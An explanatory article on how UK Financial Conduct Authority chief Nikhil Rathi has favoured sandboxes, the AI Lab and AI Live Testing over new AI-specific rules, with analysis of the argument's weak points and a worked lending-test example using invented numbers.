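# Nikhil Rathi and the FCA's AI Lab, sandboxes and AI Live Testing

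## Why Rathi favours testing over new AI rules

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how financial firms in the United Kingdom, including banks, lenders, insurers, advisers and trading firms, treat their customers and behave in the market. Its main objectives are to protect consumers, protect the integrity of markets and promote competition in consumers' interests. Since 2023 it has also had a secondary objective of helping the UK economy grow and compete internationally. Nikhil Rathi has been its chief executive since October 2020.

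Under Rathi, the FCA has declined to write rules specifically for AI. Firms that use AI must follow the same rules that govern the rest of their business, and the FCA helps them test their systems. Its services include the Digital Sandbox, where firms develop early ideas on supplied data; the AI Lab, a wider group of services; the Supercharged Sandbox, which adds computing power; and AI Live Testing, for systems about to enter real markets. Rathi has argued for this approach in speeches and letters since 2023, and his reasons have changed over that time.

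### The rules he relies on

Rathi calls the FCA's approach outcomes-based, meaning that its rules set the results firms must achieve and firms choose the methods. Such a rule might require that customers understand a loan before they take it, whether a person, a leaflet or a chatbot explains it. The rule covers AI because it isn't tied to any particular technology.

Rathi's argument relies mainly on two sets of rules. The Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named senior managers accountable for what happens in their area of a firm. If a bank's credit model turns down people it should have accepted, the bank must answer for the result under the Duty, as must a named senior manager for the model under the Regime.

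Rathi held this view of the Duty before he began speaking regularly about AI. In October 2022, Rathi (2022) told a City audience in *The role of the FCA in a changing regulatory landscape* that the effort firms put into the Duty at the start should mean fewer new rules later. His position on AI therefore looks more like a general preference for broad standards, which AI then seemed to vindicate, than a theory of AI.

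The preference for testing also comes from the FCA's older Regulatory Sandbox, where firms try new products on real customers under agreed limits. Both the firms and the regulator learn from these tests. For example, when the FCA (2025) opened the sandbox to issuers of stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value, it wanted them to test safely and to help it develop its policy.

### From "for now" to "sufficient oversight"

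In July 2023, Rathi promised firms an "AI sandbox" in *Our emerging regulatory approach to Big Tech and Artificial Intelligence* (Rathi, 2023). He said the FCA regulates the use and effects of technology in financial services, not the technology itself, and was open to "testing the boundaries before deciding whether and what new regulations are needed".

He also left some large questions open in that speech. He asked whether accountability should sit with users, firms or AI developers, and whether customers who lose money because an AI system goes wrong should be compensated, or whether people who consent to an innovation should "swallow a degree of risk". On whether firms must be able to explain their models, he asked if a person making tea needs to know why water molecules speed up when heated, or only that the tea is decent. He offered the AI sandbox as one way to balance innovation and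 protection.

In *Navigating the UK's Digital Regulation Landscape* (April 2024), Rathi contrasted the EU, which was building a structure for AI regulation, with the UK, which was "not creating separate regulations to apply to AI. For now." He added that complex models might call for more attention to testing, validation and explainability. Two months later, he told an investment industry conference that the FCA was not looking to "put the brakes" on AI, as Dojan reported in *Nikhil Rathi*.

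Rathi had dropped the qualifier by January 2025. The government wanted regulators to do more for economic growth, and he had already conceded in October 2024 that "the jury is out" on whether the FCA was helping, according to Uhlig in *FCA CEO*. The year's plans in his letter to the Prime Minister, the FCA's *A new approach to ensure regulators and regulations support growth* (2025), included "Avoid additional regulations for AI by relying on existing frameworks." This appears under the heading of digital innovation and productivity, alongside pension dashboards and a sandbox for digital securities. Avoiding new AI rules had become a growth measure, which gives the FCA a reason to keep avoiding them that is unrelated to how fast models improve.

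Rathi told the Financial Times Global Banking Summit in December 2025 that the FCA had avoided AI-specific rules because the frontier of the technology was "moving every three to six months", according to Starling Insights' *Why AI Requires a Different Regulatory Approach* (2025). He pointed to the EU, which had just paused parts of its AI Act, as a warning about detailed rules that quickly become outdated.

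In *A reform-minded regulator*, a speech at a lunch for foreign bankers in April 2026, Rathi (2026) said that "our existing frameworks provide sufficient oversight" and that this gave the UK a competitive edge. In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, a speech at an event held by the trade body techUK in June, Rathi (2026) was blunter, saying "Legislation will never keep up." He accepted that some areas would still need detailed rules but did not name them. He also announced that the Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance that the FCA had commissioned, would follow within weeks. FIN.'s *FCA speaks on regulation in the age of AI* (2026) found that the June speech changed the FCA's emphasis but not its stance.

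At the City of London's annual City Dinner in October 2026, Rathi argued directly against relying on new rules. Lyon (2026), in *Threats to financial system 'on steroids' after AI boom, FCA chief warns*, quotes him describing the temptation to say "Write more rules, but do it damned well faster". He said a regulator whose only response was to do this would be "stuck chasing yesterday's market".

### The argument and its weak points

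Put together from these statements, the case runs roughly like this:

1. AI changes every few months.
2. Legislation and detailed rules take much longer, so they are out of date when they arrive.
3. Existing rules already set the outcomes firms must deliver and say who is accountable.
4. Regulator and firms should therefore learn how those rules apply to AI by testing systems together.

Rathi has given two figures for the speed of change: the three to six months above, and a doubling of AI capabilities every seven months, which he attributed in April 2026 to "some metrics". Both describe how quickly the technology advances, but a conduct regulator writes rules about harms to customers, which may change at a different pace. In 2023 Rathi worried about biased data, invented facts, deepfake scams and decisions that nobody could explain, and the same list would still have applied three years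 later. A rule about what a lender must tell an applicant refused by a model would not expire when a better model came out. Speed is a good argument against rules that name particular techniques or set technical thresholds, but a much weaker one against rules about conduct.

The claim that law is too slow doesn't distinguish Acts of Parliament from the FCA's own rules and guidance. The FCA can issue guidance without waiting for Parliament. In the same April 2026 speech in which he warned of rules that are "quickly outdated", Rathi announced guidance, published that day, on how firms can use distributed ledger technology, the shared digital record-keeping behind cryptoassets. He also said that merging the FCA's supervision and policy teams had helped it turn market feedback into better rules more quickly. Parliament's slowness therefore doesn't settle whether the FCA should do something similar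 for AI. Rathi seems to accept this in part, since in June he promised a publication on good and poor AI practice later in the year.

His two examples help his case less than they seem to. Buy Now Pay Later credit took about six years to come within the FCA's remit, and Rathi stressed that the regulator "did not wait six years to intervene". Even so, the product grew outside the rules for six years, and it eventually took legislation to bring it in. The EU's pause doesn't show by itself that the rule had become outdated, because legislators can also postpone a rule when companies are not ready for it.

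Rathi's case rests mostly on the claim that existing rules already cover AI. That is true only if the harm happens inside a regulated firm, the firm can detect it, and a senior manager can prevent it. The Consumer Duty protects retail customers, so it helps little when AI agents manage liquidity or trade in wholesale markets, which is one of the uses Rathi expects to grow. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime identifies a responsible person, but it does not settle what counts as reasonable care when that person cannot see how the AI system reaches its decisions.

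In 2023 Rathi took seriously a suggestion in Parliament that the people who run AI systems should have a separate accountability regime, since they may never have held a role that the regulator scrutinises. In April 2026 he instead described changes that loosened the existing regime. They cut the number of roles needing certification by around 15% and raised many of the thresholds for the stricter tier by 30%. He said this would not compromise accountability, and he may well be right, since the 15% comes from people who held several overlapping certifications. But the changes don't address the gap he discussed in 2023.

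Some of the AI that people use for financial advice is not offered by any regulated firm. In October 2026, *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* (Grice, 2026) reported that the FCA was calling on AI providers to do more to protect consumers as more people turned to the technology. Someone who asks a general-purpose chatbot what to do with a pension may never deal with a firm that owes them the Consumer Duty, or with a senior manager whom the FCA can hold to account. An appeal to providers is weaker than a rule. Rathi himself asked in 2023 whether AI developers should carry some of the responsibility, and the existing framework does not answer that question when no regulated firm is involved.

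The case for testing depends on lessons from the firms that take part reaching the rest of the roughly 50,000 that the FCA regulates, and on those lessons lasting. Rathi's own argument about speed weakens the second assumption. If the frontier moves every three to six months, what a firm and the FCA learn about one system this spring is ageing by the autumn too. Perhaps the lessons are more general, such as how to monitor a model or when to bring in a person, but the FCA could write those down as guidance for everyone. Testing and rule-making are compatible in any case. For stablecoins, Rathi himself described firms testing "while we develop regulation in step with the market".

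Rathi makes the general case and leaves most of the detail to Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, who fronts most of the documents about the programme. She reported broad support for AI Live Testing in *Harnessing AI and technology to deliver the FCA's 2025 strategic priorities* (Rusu, 2025) and addressed a Bloomberg policy event on the subject in October 2026 in *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (Rusu, 2026). Her claims for particular services do not necessarily represent Rathi's views. When he listed the FCA's AI services in April and June 2026, he named the AI Lab and the Supercharged Sandbox both times but did not mention AI Live Testing either time.

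### What firms get, and what he expects of them

Rathi has offered firms some tolerance for mistakes. Starling Insights reports that at the December 2025 summit he told bankers to "go and innovate", said the FCA would not "come after you every time something goes wrong", and called for a different relationship between the regulator and the firms it oversees.

Rathi laid the groundwork for this in his January 2025 letter, writing that the FCA would take greater risks to support growth, but that the government and Parliament had to accept that there would be failures. "We will not stop all harm", he warned, and he suggested "metrics for tolerable failures" within the system. Reggiori Wilkes and James (2025), in *UK finance regulator warns government over 'harm' from reduced regulation*, reported the letter for Reuters as a warning that the government's drive would bring more failures and more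 harm to consumers and businesses. In a reply to the Treasury, the FCA (2026) said that such trade-offs were not for the regulator alone to decide.

This partly answers the 2023 question about who bears the losses. Some customers will, and Rathi wants politicians to share responsibility for that choice. Yet when he accepted a second term, Rathi (2025), in *Reappointment Letter to the Board of the Financial Conduct Authority*, agreed with the Chancellor that the new attitude to risk "must not come at the expense of consumer protection". These positions are hard to reconcile fully, because if a regulator tolerates more failures in retail finance, consumers will sometimes bear the losses.

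The offer also gives a firm's lawyers little to rely on. A remark at a conference gives no legal protection, and Rathi did not say which errors the FCA would let pass. In the January 2025 letter, he refused to rule out redress (compensation that firms pay to customers) in cases of serious misconduct.

Rathi said in June 2026 that accountability for regulated activities "must remain clear", with the right human oversight, even where AI agents carry out transactions themselves. He expects boards to understand the risks of frontier AI, the most capable models. He also expects firms to map how far they depend on model providers and other outside suppliers, and to talk to the FCA promptly, including about any worry that cooperating with rivals might breach competition law. In 2024 he said that firms relying on third parties would still have to make sure their own services were resilient. In April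 2026 he described the FCA as "increasingly hawkish" on market abuse and insider trading.

### From opportunity to system-wide risk

In a 2023 speech, Rathi presented AI mainly as an opportunity that needed guardrails. He cited a US study in which an AI tool raised the productivity of more than 5,000 customer support agents by 14%, and he hoped AI would improve financial guidance for people who cannot afford an adviser. He also described how a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon had jolted markets that May, and he already wanted standards for the cloud and AI suppliers on which many firms depend. But much of the speech concerned problems that a single firm could cause or prevent, such as a biased model or an unexplained decision.

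The tone had changed by the City Dinner of October 2025, where Rathi (2025) spoke about the part finance plays in national defence and resilience. By June 2026 he was describing a growing part of the FCA's job as "stewardship, as well as supervision". He used "stewardship" to mean helping firms and markets through technological change and working with them to understand new risks, if necessary before legislation catches up. He also expected the FCA to use its system-wide powers, including those under competition law, as "a regular part of our toolkit". He noted that technology and cyber problems accounted for 98% of the operational incidents firms reported to the FCA the year before.

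At the October 2026 dinner, Rathi called the threats to market integrity "as serious as I have seen them" and said that fast-emerging technologies were putting them "on steroids". EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026) reports from the draft of that speech that the FCA should work out which of its existing powers can deal with the damage when a threat from outside its boundary harms the markets inside it. According to the draft, the FCA might also use its own AI agents to review cases and flag gaps for staff, leaving human specialists to judge possible market manipulation and risks to the wider system.

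Rathi now thinks the dangers are greater, and still thinks new rules are mostly the wrong response. This is coherent if one accepts his account of speed, but it requires testing to do more than his 2023 position did. A trial of one bank's AI system can show how that system treats customers. It shows much less about what happens when dozens of banks rely on the same model and it fails, or when their agents all react to a price fall in the same way.

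*Bailey calls for greater AI testing as risks to economy rise* (Lyon, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, wanted governments to do more testing of frontier models before their public launch. That would catch some faults before any bank had bought the model, whereas the FCA's services start with a financial firm and its planned use of AI. For risks that many firms share, Rathi has looked mainly to tools other than testing, such as the Critical Third Parties regime, under which regulators oversee suppliers whose failure could disrupt the whole sector. He has also said the FCA will help banks, other companies and public authorities share intelligence about frontier AI where competition law might otherwise make firms hesitate.

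## The AI Lab's consultations and sandboxes

### The Digital Sandbox

The FCA's AI services grew out of the Digital Sandbox, which involves no real customers and addresses the difficulty start-ups have in getting data. For example, a start-up needs payment records to develop software that spots fraudulent payments, but a bank can't simply hand its customers' records to an unproven company.

Rathi inherited the Regulatory Sandbox, which is years older than his tenure. The FCA ran the Digital Sandbox's first pilot with the City of London Corporation, the local authority for London's financial district. The pilot began in October 2020, the month Rathi took over, so the planning must have started before him. According to the OECD, it lasted until February 2021 and covered finance for small businesses, fraud, and the financial resilience of vulnerable customers. A second pilot, on sustainability,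 ran from October 2021 to March 2022. The FCA's *Digital Sandbox sustainability pilot report* notes that the Kalifa Review, a study of the UK's financial technology industry, had meanwhile recommended a permanent version.

Under Rathi, the FCA announced the permanent digital sandbox on 20 July 2023, the month in which he also promised firms an AI sandbox, and opened it on 1 August (Regulation Tomorrow, *FCA announces launch of permanent digital sandbox*, 2023). The FCA did not design it specifically for AI, but AI firms soon took it up. Rusu (2024), in *Ten years of FCA innovation*, counted 53 AI-related applications in about its first 14 months, almost half of the total.

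The Digital Sandbox mainly gives firms data. Markets Media's *FCA launches permanent digital sandbox* reported over 200 data sets in 2023, and the FCA's *Digital Sandbox* page now reports more than 300. Some of the data is synthetic, meaning artificial records that resemble real ones without describing real people. The rest is public or comes from real records with identities removed or replaced with codes. The data covers transactions, loans, investments and company accounts. The Global City's *Synthetic data solutions* (2023) reported that the FCA and the City of London were also preparing a synthetic data set on authorised push payment fraud, in which criminals trick people into sending the money themselves. Firms also get a place to write and run their software, over 1,000 connections through which programs can request data, and industry mentors.

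A firm can apply at any time and should hear back within a month. If the FCA accepts it, a case officer follows the project, which typically lasts three to twelve months and ends with a video demonstration and a summary report. The FCA expects applicants to have a business plan, a revenue model and measures of success. In 2025 it accepted 35% of 74 applications, according to its *Innovation Insights*.

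The evidence that the Digital Sandbox helps is fairly thin. The FCA reports that almost six in ten of the small and medium-sized firms in the two pilots made positive progress, but it counts an industry award as progress, along with funding, a partnership or a product launch. It doesn't compare these firms with similar ones that stayed outside, and none of these measures shows whether customers were better off.

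### The AI Lab and what firms told it

Rusu announced the AI Lab in the same speech, on 17 October 2024. It began with four programmes: the AI Input Zone, the AI Sprint, the AI Spotlight and the Supercharged Sandbox. In one speech Rusu dates the launch to October 2024, when the Lab was announced, but *Supercharging the digital sandbox* (Rusu, 2025) dates it to January 2025, when the first events took place.

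The Input Zone is an online questionnaire. In its first round, which closed on 31 January 2025, the FCA sought views from a wide range of people in the market. A&O Shearman's *UK Financial Conduct Authority Seeks Views on Use of AI* lists the questions. The FCA asked which AI uses firms were considering, what obstacles they faced, whether current regulation was good enough, and whether rule changes or extra guidance would help.

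In June 2025 Rusu reported that respondents strongly supported an approach based on outcomes and principles. They thought a separate framework for AI "wouldn't be helpful at this stage", but wanted practical help in applying the existing rules. Rusu did not say how many had answered or how opinion divided. While the Input Zone was still open, Rathi had already promised in his letter to the Prime Minister to avoid additional AI regulations. The answers may well have been as favourable as Rusu said, since few industries ask for more rules, but the consultation is a weaker justification for the policy because the FCA committed itself before it had all the answers.

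Later rounds were narrower. The FCA next asked for the experiences of small firms, typically those with fewer than 100 employees, by 30 January 2026. This made sense because small firms have to interpret the same rules as large banks with far fewer lawyers. TradeInformer's *FCA opens AI Input Zone survey* (2026) describes another round, which closed on 19 June 2026 and asked firms where regulatory clarity would help. The FCA said at the same time that it would not introduce AI-specific rules, so respondents could influence how it explained its existing framework but were unlikely to persuade it to replace that framework.

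The AI Sprint brought 115 people from financial firms, technology providers, universities, regulators and consumer groups to the FCA's London office on 29 and 30 January 2025. Working in teams, they first discussed how AI in finance might develop over five years, then discussed the current rules. They expected AI financial advisers, more personal services and more automated compliance. The FCA's *AI Sprint summary* (2025) groups what they said under four themes: clarity about how existing rules apply, trust, cooperation between everyone involved, and safe places to test. One suggestion was that AI should "at least be held to as high standards as a human process".

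The FCA drew five commitments from the Sprint: to launch the Supercharged Sandbox, consider where uncertainty about regulation was holding firms back, work with international standard-setters, cooperate with other regulators, and keep communicating with firms. The sandbox was the most concrete of these, but Rusu had announced it three months before the Sprint, so participants could have influenced its design but not the decision to build it. To address the uncertainty, the FCA and the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, asked trade associations for more detail about problems with data protection and privacy. Rusu later said the Sprint "formed our outcome-based approach to AI regulation", but the FCA had already set out that approach in its AI Update of April 2024.

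The AI Spotlight collects firms' own projects. Its first showcase took place on 28 January 2025, the day before the Sprint, and in June Rusu unveiled an online collection that users can filter by theme, such as fraud detection or explainability. Applications remain open, and the FCA plans joint Spotlight events with Singapore's financial regulator. Rusu presented the collection as a response to people who ask her "what good looks like". Compliance officers can use it to see what other firms have tried, but not whether the FCA would be content with it. The FCA gave its own examples of good and poor practice in October 2026, in *AI in financial services* (2026), which draws partly on the Supercharged Sandbox.

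### How the Supercharged Sandbox works

The FCA launched the Supercharged Sandbox in June 2025 with Nvidia, the leading maker of the chips that run AI models. It adds computing power, AI software and richer data to the Digital Sandbox. Rusu said it would help those who "lack the capabilities" to test their AI ideas. But any organisation could apply, and the first group included established lenders such as Virgin Money and Shawbrook.

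The participation pack for that group, the FCA's *Supercharged Sandbox* (2025), lays out the process:

1. Between 9 June and 11 August 2025, a firm applied through the Digital Sandbox website. It described what it wanted to build, which problem this would solve, who would benefit, what was new about it, and how much computing and data it needed.
2. A panel from several parts of the FCA judged the applications. It looked at relevance to finance, likely benefit to UK consumers or markets, and whether the firm could achieve something useful in three months. It also considered which projects would fit together in a group.
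3. On 30 September the chosen firms joined an online bootcamp. Each received a private workspace in the cloud, an FCA coordinator and mentors who knew the industry.
4. Until 9 January 2026 the firms built and tested a proof of concept, an early version that shows whether an idea can work. They had to record their progress and raise problems early.
5. Each firm submitted a final report with a short video and demonstrated its work at a showcase.

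Nvidia supplied access to graphics processing units, chips that suit training and running AI models because they perform many calculations at once. It also supplied software tools for preparing data, adapting existing models, making a model answer from a chosen set of documents, and building agents. NayaOne, a London company, runs the underlying platform, as it does for the Digital Sandbox.

Taking part in the sandbox gives a firm no legal protection. The FCA warns on its *Supercharged Sandbox* page that participation does not indicate "approval, endorsement, or authorisation" of a product. A firm with a promising result still has to show that it meets the rules, and the FCA may refer it to another service, such as AI Live Testing if the system is ready for real use.

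### What synthetic data can and cannot show

Napier AI, which makes software to detect financial crime, sent five data scientists to the first cohort. According to RegTech Analyst's *Napier AI joins FCA AI Sandbox launch*, they planned to test new algorithms for finding patterns of money laundering in synthetic data. Synthetic data suits this work because its creators know which records represent crimes and can score a system accurately. A bank's own records mark only the laundering that somebody caught, so a system that finds a missed case will appear to be wrong. The creators can also add as many rare cases as they like, and several firms can work on the same data without exposing anyone's account.

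The results do not carry over directly to a real bank, partly because crime is much rarer there. Suppose a fraud detector catches 90% of fraudulent payments and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. In a synthetic set of 10,000 payments that includes 1,000 frauds, it raises 900 correct alerts and 90 false ones, so about 91% of its alerts are right. If only one real payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, the same detector catches 90 frauds among 100,000 payments and flags 999 honest payments, so only about 8% of its alerts are right. Its error rates haven't changed, but the bank needs many more people to check alerts, and hundreds of honest customers may find their payments blocked. Developers can allow for this if they know the true rate of fraud, but they may not be able to learn it from the synthetic data.

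Other gaps are harder to correct with arithmetic. Criminals change their methods once a new detector starts to catch them, but an artificial data set contains only the methods its makers thought of or copied. If the makers modelled their records on past lending decisions, the records may reproduce the old unfairness. If they smoothed it out, a credit model may look fairer in the sandbox than it will in use. Synthetic customers also cannot misunderstand a chatbot, ignore its warning or complain afterwards as real ones do. A good result in the sandbox is therefore a reason to move to a more realistic test. A bad result is more informative, because a system that fails on tidy artificial data is unlikely to do better on messy real data.

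### The first cohort

The FCA received 132 applications for the first cohort. Its AI Lab page lists 23 successful firms, and NayaOne gives the same number, but the FCA's current page on the sandbox gives 22. Of the 23, eleven worked on retail finance, including the savings app Chip and the Principality building society, and twelve on wholesale markets and compliance. Applicants tended to be firms that sell tools to other firms. Makers of regulatory compliance technology submitted 38% of the applications, according to FCA figures.

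Rathi opened the showcase, held on 28 and 29 January 2026, where 20 of the firms presented. NayaOne's *Inside the FCA's Supercharged Sandbox Showcase* (2026) reports that several teams had rethought their designs, narrowed their aims, or made their AI agents less risky after sustained testing. That would be a good result, because changing a design costs less before launch than after. But NayaOne supplies the platform and doesn't identify the teams or say what went wrong. It also describes five months of testing, although the programme ran for a little over three. The FCA's *Supercharged Sandbox Showcase* (2026), a promotional video, consists of praise from unnamed delegates. One makes the useful point that people using AI in finance half expect a regulator to tell them no, so an early chance to experiment saves them time and money.

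The fullest account of a single project comes from Aveni, a company that sells AI to financial firms. It used the sandbox to test Agent Assure, a product that checks whether AI agents treat customers properly. The trial included a guidance agent, apparently for products such as life insurance. Before an agent launches, Agent Assure runs it through simulated conversations and turns the results into a risk report that a senior manager can keep on file. After launch, it is meant to monitor the agent's conversations as they happen. Smaller language models do the checking so that the main model does not check its own output.

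Aveni concludes from this that checking about 2% to 3% of conversations with customers, as firms have traditionally done for their staff, is not enough when an agent handles the work of a thousand advisers. It says independent checking models "hold up better" than a model that assesses itself. It also wants records detailed enough for a compliance officer to reconstruct, within minutes, what an agent did and why.

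These are sensible ideas, and the point about samples shows a problem with the Sprint's suggestion of holding AI to the human standard. A firm that checks 3% of its advisers' calls has only a rough idea of what that standard is. But Aveni's account is weak evidence. It gives no error rates for the independent checkers or for the self-assessment they supposedly beat, and two models with similar training may share blind spots. The sandbox had no connection to live systems, so the monitoring can only have run on simulated or stored conversations. Aveni also claims that general-purpose models reach "roughly 70%" of the quality a UK regulator will accept, but it doesn't explain the figure, and it recommends its own specialist models as the remedy. The company was applying to AI Live Testing next, where real use could answer some of these questions.

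FinregE, which sells software for tracking regulation, took on a problem better suited to a sandbox. It set out to build a system that answers questions about the FCA Handbook, the regulator's very long rulebook, based on what each firm has permission to do. A lender could ask which rules apply to it and get an answer for lenders. Experts can check such answers against the Handbook's text, so the lack of real customers matters much less. FinregE describes the project's aims but does not report the system's accuracy. The project still suggests that firms find it hard to tell which existing rules apply to them, since they would otherwise have little use for such a tool.

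### The second cohort and its suppliers

The second cohort began on 13 July 2026 and has access until 31 December, nearly twice as long as the first cohort had. The FCA chose 21 organisations from 199 applications, accepting about 11%, compared with about 17% for the first cohort. The cohort includes the pensions company Scottish Widows, the payments firm TrueLayer, the debt charity Money Advice Trust, and Ubyx, which is taking part with Amazon.

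Agentic AI, which carries out tasks and transactions itself instead of only giving information, features more prominently this time. Aveni reports that the FCA asked applicants for agents that handle compliance, deal with customers or make payments. The chosen projects include safer payments and shopping by agents, fraud detection, AI governance, access to finance for underserved consumers, and the automation of compliance. In a sandbox, a firm can check whether a payment agent keeps to a spending limit or pays a fake invoice, but it can't learn much about how a real customer reacts when the agent buys the wrong thing, or who ends up paying for the mistake.

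Nvidia and NayaOne stayed on, and Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, joined them. The FCA said participants would get Claude, as well as Claude Code for programming and Claude Cowork for office tasks. Rusu said this would give firms "the technology they need to accelerate innovation".

The arrangement fits awkwardly with Rathi's advice that firms map how far they depend on model providers, because the FCA is introducing firms to one provider's models as they choose what to build on. Changing supplier later costs money, so a prototype that relies on Claude or Nvidia's software may well become a product that does. The FCA also has an interest in keeping good relations with companies whose products it may one day need to criticise. On the other hand, start-ups could not easily afford this equipment themselves, and a test on outdated models would teach the FCA little about what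 firms will use. In its announcement, the FCA argues only for access. It does not address dependence or say whether participants can compare Claude with a rival's model on the same task. Such a comparison would be an inexpensive way to reduce the problem and would also show firms how hard it is to switch.

Demand has grown faster than the number of places, both in the AI Lab and in other innovation services. The FCA's *What we're learning from firms engaging with our innovation services* (2026) reports that 37% of applications to the Regulatory Sandbox and Innovation Pathways, its advice service for innovative firms, involved AI, up from 31% in 2025.

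In January 2026 the Centre for Finance, Technology and Entrepreneurship (CFTE, 2026), a London training company, announced a ten-week AI Lab Supercharged Academy with the FCA. The academy covers the use of AI in finance, product development, and what regulators and financial institutions expect. The two also planned an AI in Finance Observatory to collect examples from the sandbox and the Spotlight. By July they had added the Agentic Academy, another ten-week programme for selected firms. In a disclaimer for the January programmes, CFTE stated that the FCA had not assessed whether any participant complied with its rules and that firms remained responsible for compliance.

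## How AI Live Testing works

### From prototype to real customers

A firm whose AI product works in a sandbox still has to decide whether to offer it to customers, and by 2025 many firms were hesitating. According to the FCA's *Proposal for AI Live Testing* (2025), 75% of the 118 firms that answered a survey by the FCA and the Bank of England were already using AI, and another 10% planned to within three years. But most uses were internal. A bank might use a model to summarise its own paperwork but not to advise customers.

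The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) says many firms reported that their prototypes showed technical merit but stalled because of regulatory uncertainty and a shortage of skills. In *AI Live Testing*, Towers (2026), the head of the FCA's data science unit, calls this "POC paralysis" (POC is short for proof of concept).

AI Live Testing gives these firms technical and regulatory help as they start using a developed AI system with real customers. The AI company Faculty helped scope it, according to its *FCA to pilot ‘AI Live Testing’ initiative*. The older Regulatory Sandbox also involves real customers, but it prioritises firms that can apply for authorisation within three months, as the FCA's *Theme 4* explains. AI Live Testing is mostly for firms that already have the permissions they need.

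The FCA also wants to learn from the tests. In the April 2025 proposal, it asked how to tell whether a model is robust enough, how much bias a firm should remove for a given use, and what firms may do with a model whose output nobody can explain.

### Who can join, and on what terms

The FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference*, issued in January 2026, sets out the current conditions. An applicant must sell financial products or supply AI models that matter to financial services. The proposed use must also matter to finance, so a tool for recruitment or marketing may not qualify. The use should serve one of the FCA's main objectives and have the potential to help the economy grow.

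The system must be nearly ready. The firm needs a working proof of concept, plans to launch within a few months, a list of the risks specific to its AI, and a way to test for those risks in live use. In April 2025 the FCA wanted applicants to demonstrate "effective pre-deployment testing", but under the revised terms they need to show only "some" testing. This lets in firms that need help designing their tests, though some may arrive less prepared than the FCA first intended.

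A panel from several parts of the FCA picks a mix of large and small firms for each cohort, and testing lasts about six months. The firms must share test documents, relevant data and their monitoring results. The FCA can end a firm's participation at any time, for example if the firm substantially changes the AI use it is testing or makes too little progress.

In return, a firm may get what the FCA calls regulatory comfort. This can be individual guidance on how a rule applies to its case, a waiver of a rule, or a modification of one. The FCA decides case by case whether to offer any of these, and firms get no general exemption from its rules.

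The service is not an audit, and firms don't receive a certificate. In *AI Live Testing*, a 2025 article inviting firms to apply, Towers and Mueller wrote that they did not consider approving AI models to be within the FCA's remit. A bank therefore can't tell customers that the FCA has approved its chatbot.

### The test, stage by stage

Suppose a lender has built a chatbot that agrees repayment plans with customers who have fallen behind on their loans. Under the revised terms, it would go through three stages:

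1. **Discovery.** The lender, the FCA and its technical partner discuss what the chatbot is for, how it works, who oversees it and which outside suppliers it depends on. They agree on the main risks, such as a plan the customer cannot afford or a failure to notice that someone is seriously ill.
2. **Framework validation.** The FCA and its partner examine the lender's plan for testing the chatbot before and after launch. They ask whether its tests, safeguards and monitoring would catch the risks from the discovery stage. For example, the lender might plan to run simulated conversations with vulnerable customers and count how often the chatbot passes them to a person.
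3. **Testing and evaluation.** The lender runs the chatbot with real customers and monitors it against the agreed risks and measures. The FCA may ask for the monitoring data, and all the parties assess the findings together.

The validation stage gives outsiders their best chance to influence the test. The lender does the live testing itself, so if nobody has planned to measure whether customers can keep up their repayments, the results may look fine while customers get deeper into debt.

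The FCA tests the whole AI system, which includes the model, the controls on its inputs and outputs, the people who oversee it and the setting in which the firm uses it. Towers argues that the risks of an AI use can be understood only in that context. A language model that is harmless when drafting internal notes could be dangerous when recommending a pension. Human oversight also needs testing, since an employee who must approve hundreds of plans an hour is unlikely to catch many of the bad ones.

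### Advai's part

The technical partner is Advai, a London company that tests and evaluates AI systems. It helps firms assess their uses of AI and advises the FCA. Its staff on the programme have signed confidentiality agreements and work on FCA laptops. The FCA shares everything that firms submit for the programme with Advai, including unsuccessful applications.

Advai (2025) announced that it would help define what good and safe use of AI looks like in practice. This is useful work, but Advai sells AI testing and would benefit if the FCA came to expect a lot of testing. Advai had also responded to the consultation on the programme. The confidentiality agreements protect the firms' secrets but don't address this commercial interest. Publishing the test methods would help by letting other specialists check whether the methods are sensible and whether firms could carry them out without buying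 Advai's products.

### A lending test with invented numbers

The FCA illustrated its proposal with the example of a lender that uses a model to decide who gets credit. It suggested comparing approvals, loan terms and defaults across groups, limiting the number of loans, having people review decisions, and agreeing when to press a "stop button". It gave no figures, so the numbers below are invented.

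Suppose the lender caps the test at 600 loans of £2,000 each, or £1.2 million in total. It will stop making new loans if more than 7% of borrowers in either of two groups default. Each group has 500 applicants, some with low existing debts and some with high ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Low-debt applicants approved | 300 of 375 (80%) | 100 of 125 (80%) |
| High-debt applicants approved | 50 of 125 (40%) | 150 of 375 (40%) |
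| **All applicants approved** | **350 of 500 (70%)** | **250 of 500 (50%)** |
| Low-debt borrowers who default | 6 of 300 (2%) | 2 of 100 (2%) |
| High-debt borrowers who default | 4 of 50 (8%) | 12 of 150 (8%) |
| **All borrowers who default** | **10 of 350 (2.9%)** | **14 of 250 (5.6%)** |

The model approves 80% of low-debt applicants and 40% of high-debt applicants in both groups. Overall, it approves 70% of group A and 50% of group B because more people in group B have high debts. That gap looks like bias, but high-debt borrowers default more often in this example.

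This doesn't prove that the model is fair. The debt records could be less accurate for group B, or the model could rely too heavily on debt when another measure would predict repayment equally well and exclude fewer people. If high-debt borrowers in group B had defaulted much less often than those in group A, the lender would have reason to suspect the model was too strict with group B. Equal approval rates wouldn't prove fairness either, because a group with stronger finances could be treated unfairly and still be approved at the same rate. The lender has to find out why the rates differ and decide whether the reason justifies the difference.

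The lender also can't learn from the test whether the 400 people it refused would have repaid. It could lend to a few of them to find out, but some might end up with debts they can't afford. The FCA suggests adding historical data, which may help, although past lenders also never learned whether the people they refused would have repaid.

Group B's default rate is below the 7% limit, but four more defaults would bring it to 7.2% and stop the test. If each borrower in group B had a 5.6% chance of defaulting, bad luck alone would push the rate over the limit roughly one time in six. A higher limit would cause fewer false alarms but allow more harm before the lender stopped the test. Stopping protects only future applicants, so the lender also needs a plan for the borrowers who already have loans.

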